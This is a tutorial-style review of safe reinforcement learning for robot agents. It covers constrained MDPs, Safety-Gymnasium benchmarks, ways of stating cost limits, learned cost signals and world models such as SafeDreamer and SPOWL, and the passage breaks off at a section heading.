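# Safe reinforcement learning with learned world models: deep Q-learning, policy gradients and planning

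## The agent, its constraint and its learned model

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment responds, and the agent receives a number, called the reward, that scores the result. Over many attempts, it shifts towards behaviour that scores well. Safe reinforcement learning adds a limit on harm that the agent has to respect while it collects reward. The usual motivating examples are cars, power grids and robots that work beside people. Some agents also learn a *world model*, which predicts what follows each action, so they can evaluate an action before taking it. An agent with both a limit on harm and a world model can predict harm and avoid it if the predictions are accurate in the situations where harm could occur, and much of the field's difficulty lies in meeting that condition.

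### States, values and critics

A small wheeled robot has to reach a marked spot on a floor with danger zones. Its *state* is whatever determines what can happen next, here its position, its speed and the locations of the zones. An *action* is what it does in one time step, such as turning its wheels slightly left. The *policy*, written π(a|s), is the rule, often a neural network, that gives the probability of each action a in each state s. When the robot is close to a danger zone, a sensible policy might give "turn away" a probability of 0.95.

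The *return* is the sum of rewards over time. Most algorithms weight a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. If the robot earns 1 at step 10 and another 1 at step 100, and γ is 0.99, its return is 0.90 + 0.37 = 1.27. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the effect of γ with a short corridor that has a reward of 1 at one end. With γ = 0, only the last step before the reward has any value. With γ = 1, a step away from the reward in the middle of the corridor is worth as much as a step towards it, because the agent can still reach the reward later. With γ = 0.9, the shortest path to the reward has the highest return.

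The *action value* Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. If turning left leads to an expected return of 5, then Q(s, left) = 5. The *advantage* of an action is its Q minus the average return the policy gets from that state. If the average is 4, turning left has an advantage of 1. The agent doesn't know these values at first, so it trains a *critic* to estimate them. A safe agent can have two critics, a reward critic that estimates future return and a cost critic that estimates future harm, which might be about 12 more unsafe steps from the current state.

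A critic can learn from the sum of the rewards once an attempt is over. *Bootstrapping* is quicker because it sets the critic's target after a single step, as the reward just received plus γ times the critic's own estimate for the next state. With a reward of 0.1 and an estimate of 4, the target is 0.1 + 0.99 × 4 = 4.06. However, any error in the estimate for the next state also enters the target for the current one. If a cost critic wrongly rates the edge of a danger zone as harmless, training passes that rating back to the state one step earlier, and from there to the state before it.

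Agents also differ in the experience they can learn from. *Off-policy* methods can learn from data collected by earlier policies or by a human driving the robot by remote control. They can therefore use a *replay buffer*, a store of past steps that the learner can reuse, so a single collision can help train the critic many times. *On-policy* methods learn only from the current policy's data, so the robot has to collect more after each update. This affects safety as well as speed, because the robot could cause harm each time it collects data in the real world.

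### Three ways to choose an action

A *value-based method* estimates Q for each available action and takes the action with the highest estimate, except for occasional random actions that let it explore. Deep Q-learning estimates Q with a neural network trained by bootstrapping. Finding the action with the highest estimate is easy when there are five actions, but harder when an action is a continuous quantity such as a motor torque.

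A *policy-gradient method* samples actions from the policy's probabilities, then adjusts the policy's parameters to make actions with a positive advantage more likely. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the most familiar example here, also limits how much one update can change the policy. Policy-gradient methods can easily handle continuous actions such as torques. Murphy adds that they provably converge to a local optimum for many common kinds of policy, whereas Q-learning may diverge when a network replaces the table of values. However, gradient estimates vary so much from batch to batch that learning can be slow.

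A *planner* chooses each action at decision time. It uses a model of the environment to simulate candidate sequences of actions, carries out the first action of the best sequence, and then plans again from the state it reaches.

Actor-critic methods combine value estimates with an explicit policy. Soft actor-critic, for instance, trains a Q-critic off-policy from a replay buffer and trains a policy (the actor) towards actions with high estimated Q-values. PPO usually has a critic too, which it uses to estimate advantages, but it trains on-policy.

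Misjudging a risk can cause harm at different points in these designs. If deep Q-learning overrates a risky action, the agent takes it the next time it acts greedily in that state, because choosing the maximum estimated value favors overestimates. In PPO, a wrong advantage estimate changes the action probabilities only slightly, so the risky action becomes likely only after many updates in the same wrong direction. A planner with a sound objective and search can still enter a danger zone if its model omits that zone.

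### The constraint

The standard way to write a safety limit into the problem is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. Besides the reward r, the environment issues a *cost* c at each step, a separate number that records harm or danger. As Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give it, the problem is:

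maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] is the expected return of the policy, J_c(π) = E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] is its expected total cost, and d is a budget that the designer picks. If there are several kinds of harm, each has its own cost and budget. A policy is *feasible* if it keeps within every budget, and the agent has to find the feasible policy with the highest expected return.

The constraint applies to expected cost, so a robot can sometimes do better by choosing its route at random. Suppose it has a cost budget of 25 and two routes: a fast one with a return of 10 and a cost of 40, and a slow one with a return of 4 and no cost. A robot that must always take the same route has to take the slow one. A robot that takes the fast route with probability 5/8 has an expected cost of exactly 25 and an expected return of 7.75, nearly twice as much. Altman's theory allows for this, and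 Kushwaha and colleagues note that the optimal policy of a finite CMDP may have to randomise. This is a problem for methods that always take the action with the highest value. It is also a safety concern, because the randomising robot satisfies the constraint even though it incurs a cost of 40 in most of its episodes.

### What a world model predicts, and what it is for

A world model predicts what happens next, given the current situation and a proposed action. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets out a general form in which the model first condenses the history of observations and actions into an internal state. From that state and the next action, it predicts a probability distribution over the next internal state, the next observation, the reward, the safety cost and whether the episode ends. For example, if the agent is moving at full speed with a danger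 zone half a metre ahead and the proposed action is to go straight on, a good model would predict a position inside the zone, a small reward for progress and a cost of 1. The agent can feed each predicted state back into the model with a new action to produce an *imagined rollout*, which is a sequence of simulated experience.

The cost output is easy to neglect. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a variable the agent needs to choose safely. The robot's distance to its goal is the same whether or not there is a glass vase round the corner, so a model that has learned only what it needs to predict reward may not represent the vase.

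An agent can use a learned model in three ways. First, the model can generate extra training data: the robot keeps acting on the real floor, and imagined steps supplement the real ones in its training. Dyna, an early scheme, does this, and the agent can learn from the data with ordinary Q-learning. Second, the agent can train its policy entirely in imagination, using real experience only to fit the model. *SafeDojo* (2026) does this for robot policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movement. Its world model is a video predictor that takes a short block of proposed actions and generates one future frame for each. A constrained policy-gradient method then improves the policy using separate estimates of reward and cost. Third, the agent can keep using the model after deployment to compare actions at decision time, as a planner does.

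Wang and colleagues also count evaluation as a use of world models, where a model is used to test or rank policies without controlling anything. The value of such a test depends on whether the model is independent of the agent being tested.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei observe in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that agents learning by trial and error will sometimes try harmful things, which is tolerable in a simulator but may not be elsewhere. When OpenAI released that work, it described the aim in *Safety Gym* (2019) as a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them. Rollouts in a learned model cause no physical harm, and they reduce the number of real steps needed, which can be very large for model-free methods. A learned model can also predict costs before they occur. For example, a robot going too fast to stop before a danger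 zone has incurred no cost yet, and only a prediction can show that it is about to. However, the model has to learn what is dangerous from data, and if nothing in that data ever entered a danger zone, the predicted cost of entering one is a guess. It is therefore realistic to hope that a learned model will reduce the number of dangerous trials, but the claim that it will eliminate them is much stronger.

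The model is wrong in places, and the learner tends to find those places. Errors also build up over a rollout. If each predicted step has a 1 per cent chance of losing track of an obstacle, the obstacle will have vanished from about 40 per cent of the imagined futures after 50 steps. A worse problem, which Wang and colleagues stress, is that optimisation can favour exactly those actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a planner compares 200 short cuts through a danger zone, and the model has a 2 per cent chance of missing the zone in each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one short cut looks clear is then about 98 per cent, and the planner picks it because it is also the quickest way to the goal. A model that is right 98 per cent of the time therefore leads to a violation nearly every time, and comparing more short cuts would make a violation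 even more likely.

A policy trained on simulated experience from the learned model develops the same problem more slowly, as its updates gradually favour behaviour that the model overrates. The policy may no longer use the model after deployment, but it retains the behaviour it learned from it.

### Safety-Gymnasium and its measures

Much of the work compares safe agents on a common set of simulated robot tasks that began as OpenAI's Safety Gym. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and enlarged it. The simplest robot, Point, has one control for turning and one for driving, while Doggo has four legs and twelve controls. The other single-agent robots are Car, Racecar and Ant. The robots reach goals, push boxes, press buttons, run or go round in circles. The things they must avoid include fragile vases, pillars, moving objects called gremlins, and "hazards", which are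 circles on the ground. A hazard does not physically block the robot, so the robot can always take a short cut through it. Other tasks set a speed limit and reward the robot for going fast.

In the Goal task, described on Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page, the reward at each step is proportional to how much closer the robot has moved to the goal, with a bonus on arrival. The goal then moves, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. Level 1 has eight hazards and one vase, but only the hazards carry a cost. Level 2 has ten hazards and ten vases, all of which carry a cost. The robot locates them through simulated lidar, which gives sixteen distance readings for each kind of object. The layout changes between episodes so that the robot cannot memorise a route. Safety-Gymnasium returns reward and cost as separate numbers at every step.

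The first two measures are the average return and average total cost per episode. Ji and colleagues set the cost limit at 25 for their benchmark. If each unsafe step costs 1, the robot can spend 2.5 per cent of a 1,000-step episode in danger, which few people would call safe. The limit applies to the undiscounted sum of costs. At γ = 0.99, a total cost of 25 spread evenly over the episode has a discounted sum of only 2.5, so an algorithm that limits its discounted cost to 25 may be allowing ten times too much.

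Return alone is a poor measure of safety. In experiments by Ji and colleagues, plain PPO, which ignores cost, achieved a return of about 26 with the Point robot on both levels of the Goal task, but its cost per episode rose from 48 on level 1 to 159 on level 2. With HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that incurs a cost of 1 for every step above the speed limit, PPO's cost was 933 per episode. These results come from a simulator, and Ji and colleagues caution that they may not carry over to complex real applications.

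Both measures describe the agent at the time of testing. To capture harm during training, Ray and colleagues added the *cost rate*, the sum of all training costs divided by the number of environment steps. With 1,000-step episodes and a budget of 25 per episode, a cost rate of 0.025 or less means the average training episode stayed within the budget. They concede that a run that alternates between unsafe and safe behavior can score the same as a steady one, and that the average over a very long run can hide a bad start.

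Dividing cost by the number of real steps can also mislead when comparing agents with and without a world model. If a model-free agent trains for ten million steps at a cost rate of 0.02, and a model-based agent needs only one million at 0.05, the model-based agent has the higher rate but incurs a quarter of the total cost, 50,000 units against 200,000. Comparisons between the two kinds of agent therefore need to include total cost as well as the rate.

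## Stating the safety requirement

A designer has to turn "cause no harm" into a condition that an algorithm can check. The usual choice is a limit on expected total cost, but *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common formulations, and a policy can satisfy one while badly violating another. Each formulation also depends on a cost signal that marks the right states as dangerous. Even an accurate signal can come too late, because a car crash may become unavoidable several steps before it happens.

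### Averages, probabilities and hard limits

A constraint lets the designer set the limit on unsafe behavior directly. Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the agent does something unsafe is simpler, but Ray and colleagues object that a designer cannot work out before training which penalty gives the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent still acts unsafely, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot to squat and found that PPO with a well-chosen penalty did about as well as their constrained method. However, the right penalty depended heavily on the task, and they knew of no way to choose it in advance.

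Suppose the cost is 1 in every unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, and an episode runs from step 0 to step T. The main options are then:

- a budget on expected total cost: E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d
- a bound on the probability of any violation: P(sₜ is unsafe for some t ≤ T) ≤ δ
- a requirement at every state: P(sₜ is safe for every t ≤ T) = 1

A budget of 25 per 1,000-step episode doesn't limit how the dangerous steps are spread over episodes. Compare two robots:

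| Measure | Robot A: 25 unsafe steps in every episode | Robot B: 1,000 unsafe steps in one episode out of 40, none in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | 25 | 25 |
| Probability of any violation | 100% | 2.5% |
| Mean cost of the worst 5% of episodes | 25 | 500 |
| Episodes with a cost above 25 | none | 2.5% |

Both robots meet the budget, although Robot B has an occasional disastrous episode. Robot B would satisfy a 5 per cent bound on the probability of any violation, but Robot A would not. Robot A does better on *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the mean cost of the worst episodes. The better measure depends on the harm. Robot B is preferable if an unsafe step means hitting a person, and Robot A is preferable if it means a moment of excess heat in a motor. Neither robot meets a safety requirement that must hold at every state.

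Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, similarly criticize expected cost for treating rare severe events and frequent mild ones alike. They propose measuring the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in an episode. By that measure, 25 separate one-step visits to a danger zone score 1, while a single 25-step visit scores 25.

A designer can also require the budget to hold in every episode, not just on average, as *Saute RL* (2022) does. The method adds the unspent budget to the state, so a robot that has used 20 of its 25 units can base its next action on having 5 left. Wachi and colleagues show that this turns a limit on the total into a limit at each step, since the next cost must not exceed the remaining budget.

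If a violation ends the episode, a budget on expected cost is equivalent to a limit on the probability of a violation, because each episode has a cost of either 0 or 1. An expected cost of 0.01 then means that 1 per cent of episodes fail. If episodes continue after a violation, the expected number of unsafe steps is at least as large as the probability of any violation. Keeping the expected number below 0.01 therefore keeps the probability below 1 per cent, but is stricter than necessary. Robot B, for example, has a 2.5 per cent chance of a violation but an expected cost of 25.

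Mestres and colleagues use this stricter condition. Training directly on the probability tended to stall, possibly because the signal was sparse, so they instead start from a cost of 1 − δ/(T+1) for each unsafe step and −δ/(T+1) for each safe one, and require the expected total to be at most 0. Without discounting, this guarantees that the probability of any violation is at most δ. Discounting weakens the guarantee. With γ = 0.99 over 1,000 steps, a violation at the last step adds only about 0.00004 to the total, and the guaranteed bound rises to roughly 2,300 times δ. For δ = 0.01, the bound is far above 1, so it guarantees nothing unless the designer tightens the budget.

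Limits at every step suit quantities that can do damage in an instant. Kushwaha and colleagues give motor torque, drug doses and the pressure in a chemical plant as examples. Such limits also stop safe steps from cancelling out unsafe ones. If only a car's average speed were limited, it could drive 10 km/h over the limit for one minute and make up for it by driving 10 km/h under the limit for the next. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) therefore adds up only the amounts above the limit. Some requirements concern the order of events, such as staying out of a room until an alarm has stopped, and a shield can enforce these at decision time.

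Wachi and colleagues point out that stricter requirements usually reduce the reward. This creates some pressure to choose a generous budget. Published budgets are often little more than conventions. For versions of the Goal task, Ji and colleagues use 25, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) uses 20, and *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) uses 10. Mani and colleagues also train a simulated car with a budget of 1, where each collision incurs a cost. If that cost is 1, a car that crashes once per drive on average satisfies the constraint.

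### Where the cost signal comes from

In a simulator, the program has the position of every object, so it can label each step exactly. However, it labels only the events its designer chose to count, and level 1 of the Goal task leaves out the vase. A real robot also needs sensors to detect the events being counted.

Outside a simulator, an engineer can write rules. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a constraint explicit if it has a formula that a computer can check, and implicit if the system is too complex for one. Mestres and colleagues use explicit rules for a walking humanoid: its base must stay at least 0.67 metres high, its roll and pitch must stay within set angles, and its centre of pressure must stay within the area its feet support. These rules are good for preventing falls, but they don't prevent the robot from walking into a person. Ray and colleagues acknowledge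 the criticism that constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want. They reply that a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building, so a designer can probably reuse it even when the reward function has to be replaced.

For implicit constraints, a classifier can learn to recognise danger, but it needs examples of it. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (2017) describes how an agent can learn an unsafe policy from demonstrations that never enter an unsafe area. In a grid world, the learned reward was high at the goal but barely distinguished unsafe squares from their neighbours, so the resulting policy was likely to cross them. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) avoids this problem by asking people to label imagined behaviour. In a two-dimensional navigation task, its model recognised all the unsafe states in the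 test data, although the agent had visited none during training. The comparison methods could get labels only for states the agent had visited. These were rarely unsafe, so the methods learned little about unsafe states, and their agents often crashed once deployed.

People can also say which of two episodes is better. The usual way to learn a cost from such comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that a person prefers episode 1 to episode 2 at σ(Ĉ₂ − Ĉ₁). Here Ĉ is the estimated total cost of an episode and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. A difference of 2 gives a probability of 88 per cent, while differences of 10 and 100 both give almost 100 per cent. The comparisons therefore show which episode was worse but give little information about how much worse a disaster was.

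A learned cost can rank episodes correctly and still underestimate their average cost, which is a serious flaw when the constraint is an average. Suppose five episodes have true costs of 0, 5, 10, 15 and 120, with a mean of 30. Learned costs of 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 rank them the same way but have a mean of 10, so a policy that breaks a budget of 25 appears to meet it. Li and colleagues argue that real costs are often skewed like this because a robot that has one collision tends to end up in a position where it has more. In their experiments, an agent using a standard Bradley–Terry model had a true cost of 27 on the Goal task against a budget of 20, and 51 on the Button task against a budget of 40.

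The remedy pushes the estimated cost of unsafe episodes above a margin, whereas the standard method only requires it to be above zero. This reduced the true costs to 18.5 and 37.5. The margin needs tuning because a small one barely helped and a large one made the agent too cautious. The method also assumes that people's judgements contain no errors.

Someone who prefers one video of a robot to another may be judging its speed rather than its safety, and *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) argues that realistic preferences mix several unknown objectives. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) also ask people for the reasons behind their preferences. A person first drives a car inside a learned world model, where collisions do no damage, then compares short clips of the driving.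 In one sensible weighting, preferring a clip because the other was unsafe counts as a preference of 1, and preferring it for an ordinary reason counts as 0.75. Using these reasons improved the aspects of safety that people named, sometimes at the expense of performance or other aspects of safety. Because the clips come from the model, people cannot object to dangers that the clips don't show.

### States that are already lost

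Even a perfect label for crashes does not mark the moment when a crash becomes unavoidable. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call a state *irrecoverable* if it is not yet a violation but every possible sequence of actions from it leads to one. They assume that there is a horizon H* within which a violation must follow any irrecoverable state, even if the agent does everything it can to delay it.

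For example, a car is at distance x from an obstacle and has a speed v of 0, 1, 2 or 3. At each step, the car can change its speed by at most 1, and then x falls by the new speed. The car crashes if x ≤ 0.

If the car brakes as hard as it can, it travels (v−1) + (v−2) + … + 0 = v(v−1)/2 before it stops. A state is therefore safe exactly when x > v(v−1)/2. At speed 3 the car needs more than 3 units of distance, at speed 2 more than 1, and at speed 1 or 0 more than 0. Braking from a safe state always leads to another safe state, so a car that stays within this rule always has at least one safe action.

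Now suppose the car is at x = 6 with v = 3. This is safe, because immediate braking would stop it with 3 units to spare. If it keeps its speed for one step and then brakes as hard as possible, the result is different:

| Step | Action | Speed v | Distance x | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3 | 6 | safe |
| 1 | keep speed | 3 | 3 | irrecoverable |
| 2 | brake | 2 | 1 | irrecoverable |
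| 3 | brake | 1 | 0 | crash |

A one-step check tests only whether the next state is a crash. It allows the car to keep its speed, since x would still be 3, and by the time it detects a problem, no safe action is left. A two-step check also fails, because the car can still be at x = 1 after two steps. A three-step check rejects keeping speed, because every continuation ends in a crash.

From the state (x = 3, v = 3), the car takes two steps to crash, and no irrecoverable state takes longer, so H* is 2. Checking an action requires looking ahead 1 + H* = 3 steps, because the action itself uses the first. If the model is correct and the car checks every action by searching all continuations, three steps are enough to keep it safe indefinitely. With a top speed of V, H* is V − 1 and the check needs V steps, so a faster car needs a model that is accurate further ahead.

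Thomas and colleagues ask the engineer to say which states are violations, but not which are irrecoverable, since that depends on how the system moves. H* is usually unknown too. For their simulated running robots, they tried imagined rollouts of 5 and 10 steps and chose 10 because it worked slightly better.

When transitions are random, a state can be neither fully safe nor certain to lead to a violation. Suppose the car's brakes fail on 10 per cent of steps, leaving its speed unchanged. From x = 4 and v = 3, the car now needs three successful brakings in a row, so even the best policy crashes with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 27 per cent. Thomas and colleagues extend their definition to such cases by calling a state *p-irrecoverable* if the probability of a violation is at least p even under the best policy, where p is a threshold the designer has to choose.

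### Zero tolerance or a small budget

If a car's brakes are unreliable, the only policy that avoids a crash with probability 1 on an open-ended drive is to stay parked. Once the car moves, there is always some chance that the brakes will keep failing until it hits the obstacle. Requiring only that the probability of a crash stay below a small bound lets the car drive.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) points out that a learning agent must also find out which actions are catastrophic without trying them. Some methods assume full knowledge of the constraint. Others give the agent a safe fallback, and their zero-violation results generally also assume that the harm in one step is bounded and that the fallback meets the constraint by a known margin. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) considers it nearly impossible for a model-free agent to avoid all violations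 without such strong assumptions.

Severe penalties for early mistakes can also backfire. Mani and colleagues trained a deep Q-learning agent to cross a small island without entering the water. After its early failures, the agent gave low values to every state, safe or not, and moved back and forth near the start until time ran out. An agent that also received its distance from the water learned to reach the goal.

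A small violation budget during training is therefore reasonable if each violation is mild and reversible, as when a robot brushes against a foam block. It is much harder to defend if one violation could kill someone. In that case, the agent needs information about the danger before training starts, and the training limit should be at least as strict as the deployment limit.

A world model can use such information. The car can learn how its brakes work on an empty road, and if an engineer supplies the rule that x ≤ 0 is a crash, it can predict a crash without having had one. This works as long as the car behaves near the obstacle as it did on the empty road. If there is ice in front of the obstacle, the car's predictions will be wrong there, where it needs them to avoid a crash.

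## Learning a world model that predicts danger

An unexpected patch of ice can cause prediction errors in any world model, but other errors depend on the model's design. Some models can represent and predict only a short list of measured quantities. Others compress camera images into a summary, and the training objective determines whether that summary includes small hazards. Every model also needs a way to predict cost from a predicted state, which it usually has to learn from very few examples of harm.

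### Ensembles over known state variables

The simplest design requires an agent that can measure its state as a list of numbers, such as positions, speeds and joint angles. A network takes this list and an action and predicts how each number will change over one step. In *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner, 2021), each network outputs a mean and a variance for each change. It might predict that a robot will move 4 cm forward, give or take 0.5 cm. Training moves the mean towards the observed change and the variance towards the squared error of the mean. An *ensemble* consists of several such networks, which start from different random weights and are trained on the data in different orders. To imagine a rollout, the agent picks one network at random, adds the predicted change to the current state, and feeds the result back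 in.

Zanger and colleagues compute the cost with a known formula, for instance from the distance between the robot and a wall. The formula is exact, so any error in the cost comes from the predicted distance. In *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) had no such formula, because their Safety Gym robot received only a cost of 0 or 1 at each step. They trained a separate classifier, built from decision trees, to label each predicted state as safe or unsafe.

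Both versions lack any information that the list leaves out. Lidar that gives one distance per direction for each kind of object does not show a second danger zone behind a nearer one, and a model without memory cannot use earlier observations of that zone. Zanger and colleagues' method did poorly in preliminary Safety Gym experiments, which they attributed partly to this kind of missing information.

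### Recurrent latent models

A camera image doesn't come with a list of positions. Models of the Dreamer family learn their own compact description of the scene, called a *latent state*, and predict how it will change. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, added cost to this design. Their latent state has two parts: h, which summarises the past, and z, a set of discrete variables that describes the present. One step works like this:

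1. An encoder uses the current image and h to produce z.
2. A recurrent network combines h, z and the action into the next h.
3. From the next h alone, the model predicts the next z. This prediction is called ẑ.
4. Decoders use h and z to predict the image, the reward and the cost.

In imagination there is no new image, so ẑ takes the place of z. The training loss, with the weights that Huang and colleagues chose, is:

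0.1 · KL(z ‖ ẑ*) + 0.5 · KL(z* ‖ ẑ) − ln p(image) − ln p(reward) − ln p(cost)

KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the star marks the distribution that training holds fixed in that term. The first term makes z easier to predict, and the second trains the prediction to match z. The other three terms grow when the model gives a low probability to what happened.

Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, explain that without the cost term, the world model isn't trained to encode cost in its latent state, which may then lack the information a cost critic needs to learn. When Huang and colleagues gave their agent lidar readings rather than images, they instead calculated the cost from the reconstructed readings.

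The model is most likely to omit small hazards. In a 64 × 64 image, a distant vase that covers 12 pixels makes up 0.3 per cent of the picture, so the model can leave it out and still reconstruct the image well. The cost term penalises the omission only on steps where the vase affects the cost. Wang and colleagues add that hazard information in a latent state is hard to audit. A decoder helps because a person can check whether the predicted frames still show the vase, but a realistic frame can still show the wrong physics.

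### Models that keep only what affects reward and value

MuZero, which plans by tree search, and TD-MPC2, which controls simulated robots, use *value-equivalent* models. These are trained to predict rewards and future returns, not to reconstruct observations, so their latent state may or may not contain enough information to redraw the scene.

SPOWL, a safe agent that Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, built on TD-MPC2, shows how to attach cost to such a model. An encoder turns the observed state into a latent state, and a second network predicts the next latent state from this one and the action. The loss at each step has five terms:

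- the squared distance between the predicted latent state and the encoding of the state that actually followed
- the error in the predicted reward
- the error in the reward critic, whose target comes from bootstrapping
- the error in the predicted cost
- the error in the cost critic, whose target also comes from bootstrapping

Without the last two terms, such a model could be sufficient for its task and still miss the vase around the corner. The cost terms fix this only for hazards that carry a cost. In level 1 of the Goal task, where hitting the vase incurs no cost, a model like SPOWL's can leave the vase out, while a model like SafeDreamer's still gets some training signal to reconstruct it. If the designer later assigns a cost to hitting vases, the second model might need only a new cost predictor, but the first might have to relearn its encoder.

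### Does reconstruction make an agent safer?

Two sets of experiments seem to disagree about whether training a world model to reconstruct its observations improves safety. When Huang and colleagues removed the reconstruction loss from SafeDreamer on level 1 of the Goal task, cost didn't fall and reward rose more slowly. On level 2, cost fell more when they enlarged z. They suggest that a model that reconstructs the scene more accurately also predicts cost more accurately. Latyshev and colleagues added a decoder to SPOWL, with loss weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, but safety didn't improve and reward fell significantly.

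The inputs probably explain much of the difference. SafeDreamer's main experiments used camera images, which don't mark the pixels of a danger zone as important. Cost labels can teach the encoder to find those pixels, but harm is rare, whereas reconstruction provides a training signal on every step. SPOWL received lidar readings, which already located the hazards. Adding a decoder means the network must also learn to reproduce dozens of numbers, many of them irrelevant to the next action, and Latyshev and colleagues suspect that this interferes with learning the values.

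The two agents also train their encoders differently. SPOWL's encoder learns from its cost critic, whose estimates should rise as the robot approaches a danger zone. SafeDreamer trains its critics separately from its encoder, so the encoder learns about danger only from the immediate cost, and reconstruction can help it more.

Neither paper tests SPOWL with images or SafeDreamer without reconstruction on lidar, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. For an agent with a camera, keeping the reconstruction loss seems sensible unless an experiment on the actual task shows it is unnecessary. If the agent has lidar that covers every relevant hazard, a designer could reasonably start without the loss.

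### Learning from rare harm

If a robot spends 25 steps of a 1,000-step episode in danger, a cost predictor that labels every step as safe is right 97.5 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues therefore keep safe and unsafe steps in separate buffers and cap the ratio of safe to unsafe steps in the training data.

Even so, learning to recognise danger can be slow. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, in a maze task for a simulated ant robot, the cost model identified only 20–30 per cent of hazardous states after a warm start of 30,000 steps and took about 500,000 training steps to become competent. Latyshev and colleagues also found that the imbalance made early predictions of immediate cost too optimistic, which is dangerous because the policy is least reliable then.

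As the policy gets safer, it produces fewer unsafe steps, which can worsen the imbalance. Recent data become almost entirely safe, and the predictor can become worse at recognizing failures. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) addresses this by continuing to replay old unsafe steps at a controlled ratio.

Another remedy is to give rare cases more weight in the loss. *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (2025) weights each type of episode by the inverse square root of its frequency. If 1 per cent of episodes end in failure, those episodes get about 9 per cent of the total weight. In SafeDreamer, a higher weight on unsafe steps sometimes helped reduce cost, but Huang and colleagues recommend tuning the weight for each environment.

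Rebalancing also distorts the predicted probabilities. Suppose 1 per cent of real steps are unsafe, but the designer trains the predictor on equal numbers of safe and unsafe steps. This multiplies the odds of danger by 99, so a state with a true risk of 1 per cent gets a predicted risk of 50 per cent. An agent that uses this number directly may stay where it is. Dividing the predicted odds by 99 corrects the distortion, as long as the real proportion of unsafe steps stays at 1 per cent.

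### Errors that grow over a rollout

*Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a limit on how fast errors can build up over a rollout. Let ε be the largest one-step error anywhere the rollout goes. Let L be the most by which the real system can multiply the distance between two states in one step, if both receive the same action. The error after k steps is then at most:

ε · (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)

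With a one-step error of 1 cm, the limits are:

| Steps | L = 0.8 | L = 1 | L = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 cm | 1 cm | 1 cm |
| 5 | 3.4 cm | 5 cm | 7.4 cm |
| 15 | 4.8 cm | 15 cm | 72 cm |
| 50 | 5 cm | 50 cm | 455 m |

These are worst cases, and a robot in a room would not end up 455 metres from its predicted position. But *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) notes that L is usually above 1 in tasks that involve contact. A difference of 1 cm can decide whether a robot brushes past a pillar or hits it, and the two trajectories diverge quickly after that. A model can instead predict the state many steps ahead in a single jump, which avoids feeding its predictions back in, but longer jumps may be harder to learn.

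For safety, what matters is how these errors affect the predicted cost. Shmueli and Shperberg derive an exact expression for the gap between a policy's real and imagined cost over H steps:

real cost − imagined cost = Σ γᵗ (B_c(t) + γ B_V(t)), summed from t = 0 to H − 1

B_c is the average amount by which the cost predictor underestimates the cost of the current step. B_V is the average amount of future cost that the model misses because it predicts the wrong next state. For example, if a robot is about to skid into a danger zone but the model predicts that it will stop outside, the model will miss the cost even if its cost predictor is perfect.

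In their experiments with StarCraft battles and simulated robots, the second kind of error seemed to matter more. Over 14 steps, the model underestimated the real cost in 17 of 18 runs. In one battle the shortfall was 33 per cent, while the cost predictor's own bias was less than 1 per cent of the real cost. For a two-legged running robot, the shortfall was 35 per cent.

B_c and B_V are averages over the states that the current policy visits, so they change when the policy does. A robot that learns to drive twice as fast reaches states it never reached at the slower speed, and tests on the old data are weak evidence of the model's errors there. Zanger and colleagues reduce the mismatch by starting most imagined rollouts from states that similar past policies visited. The robot still needs real data at the new speed to correct the model.

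### What disagreement measures

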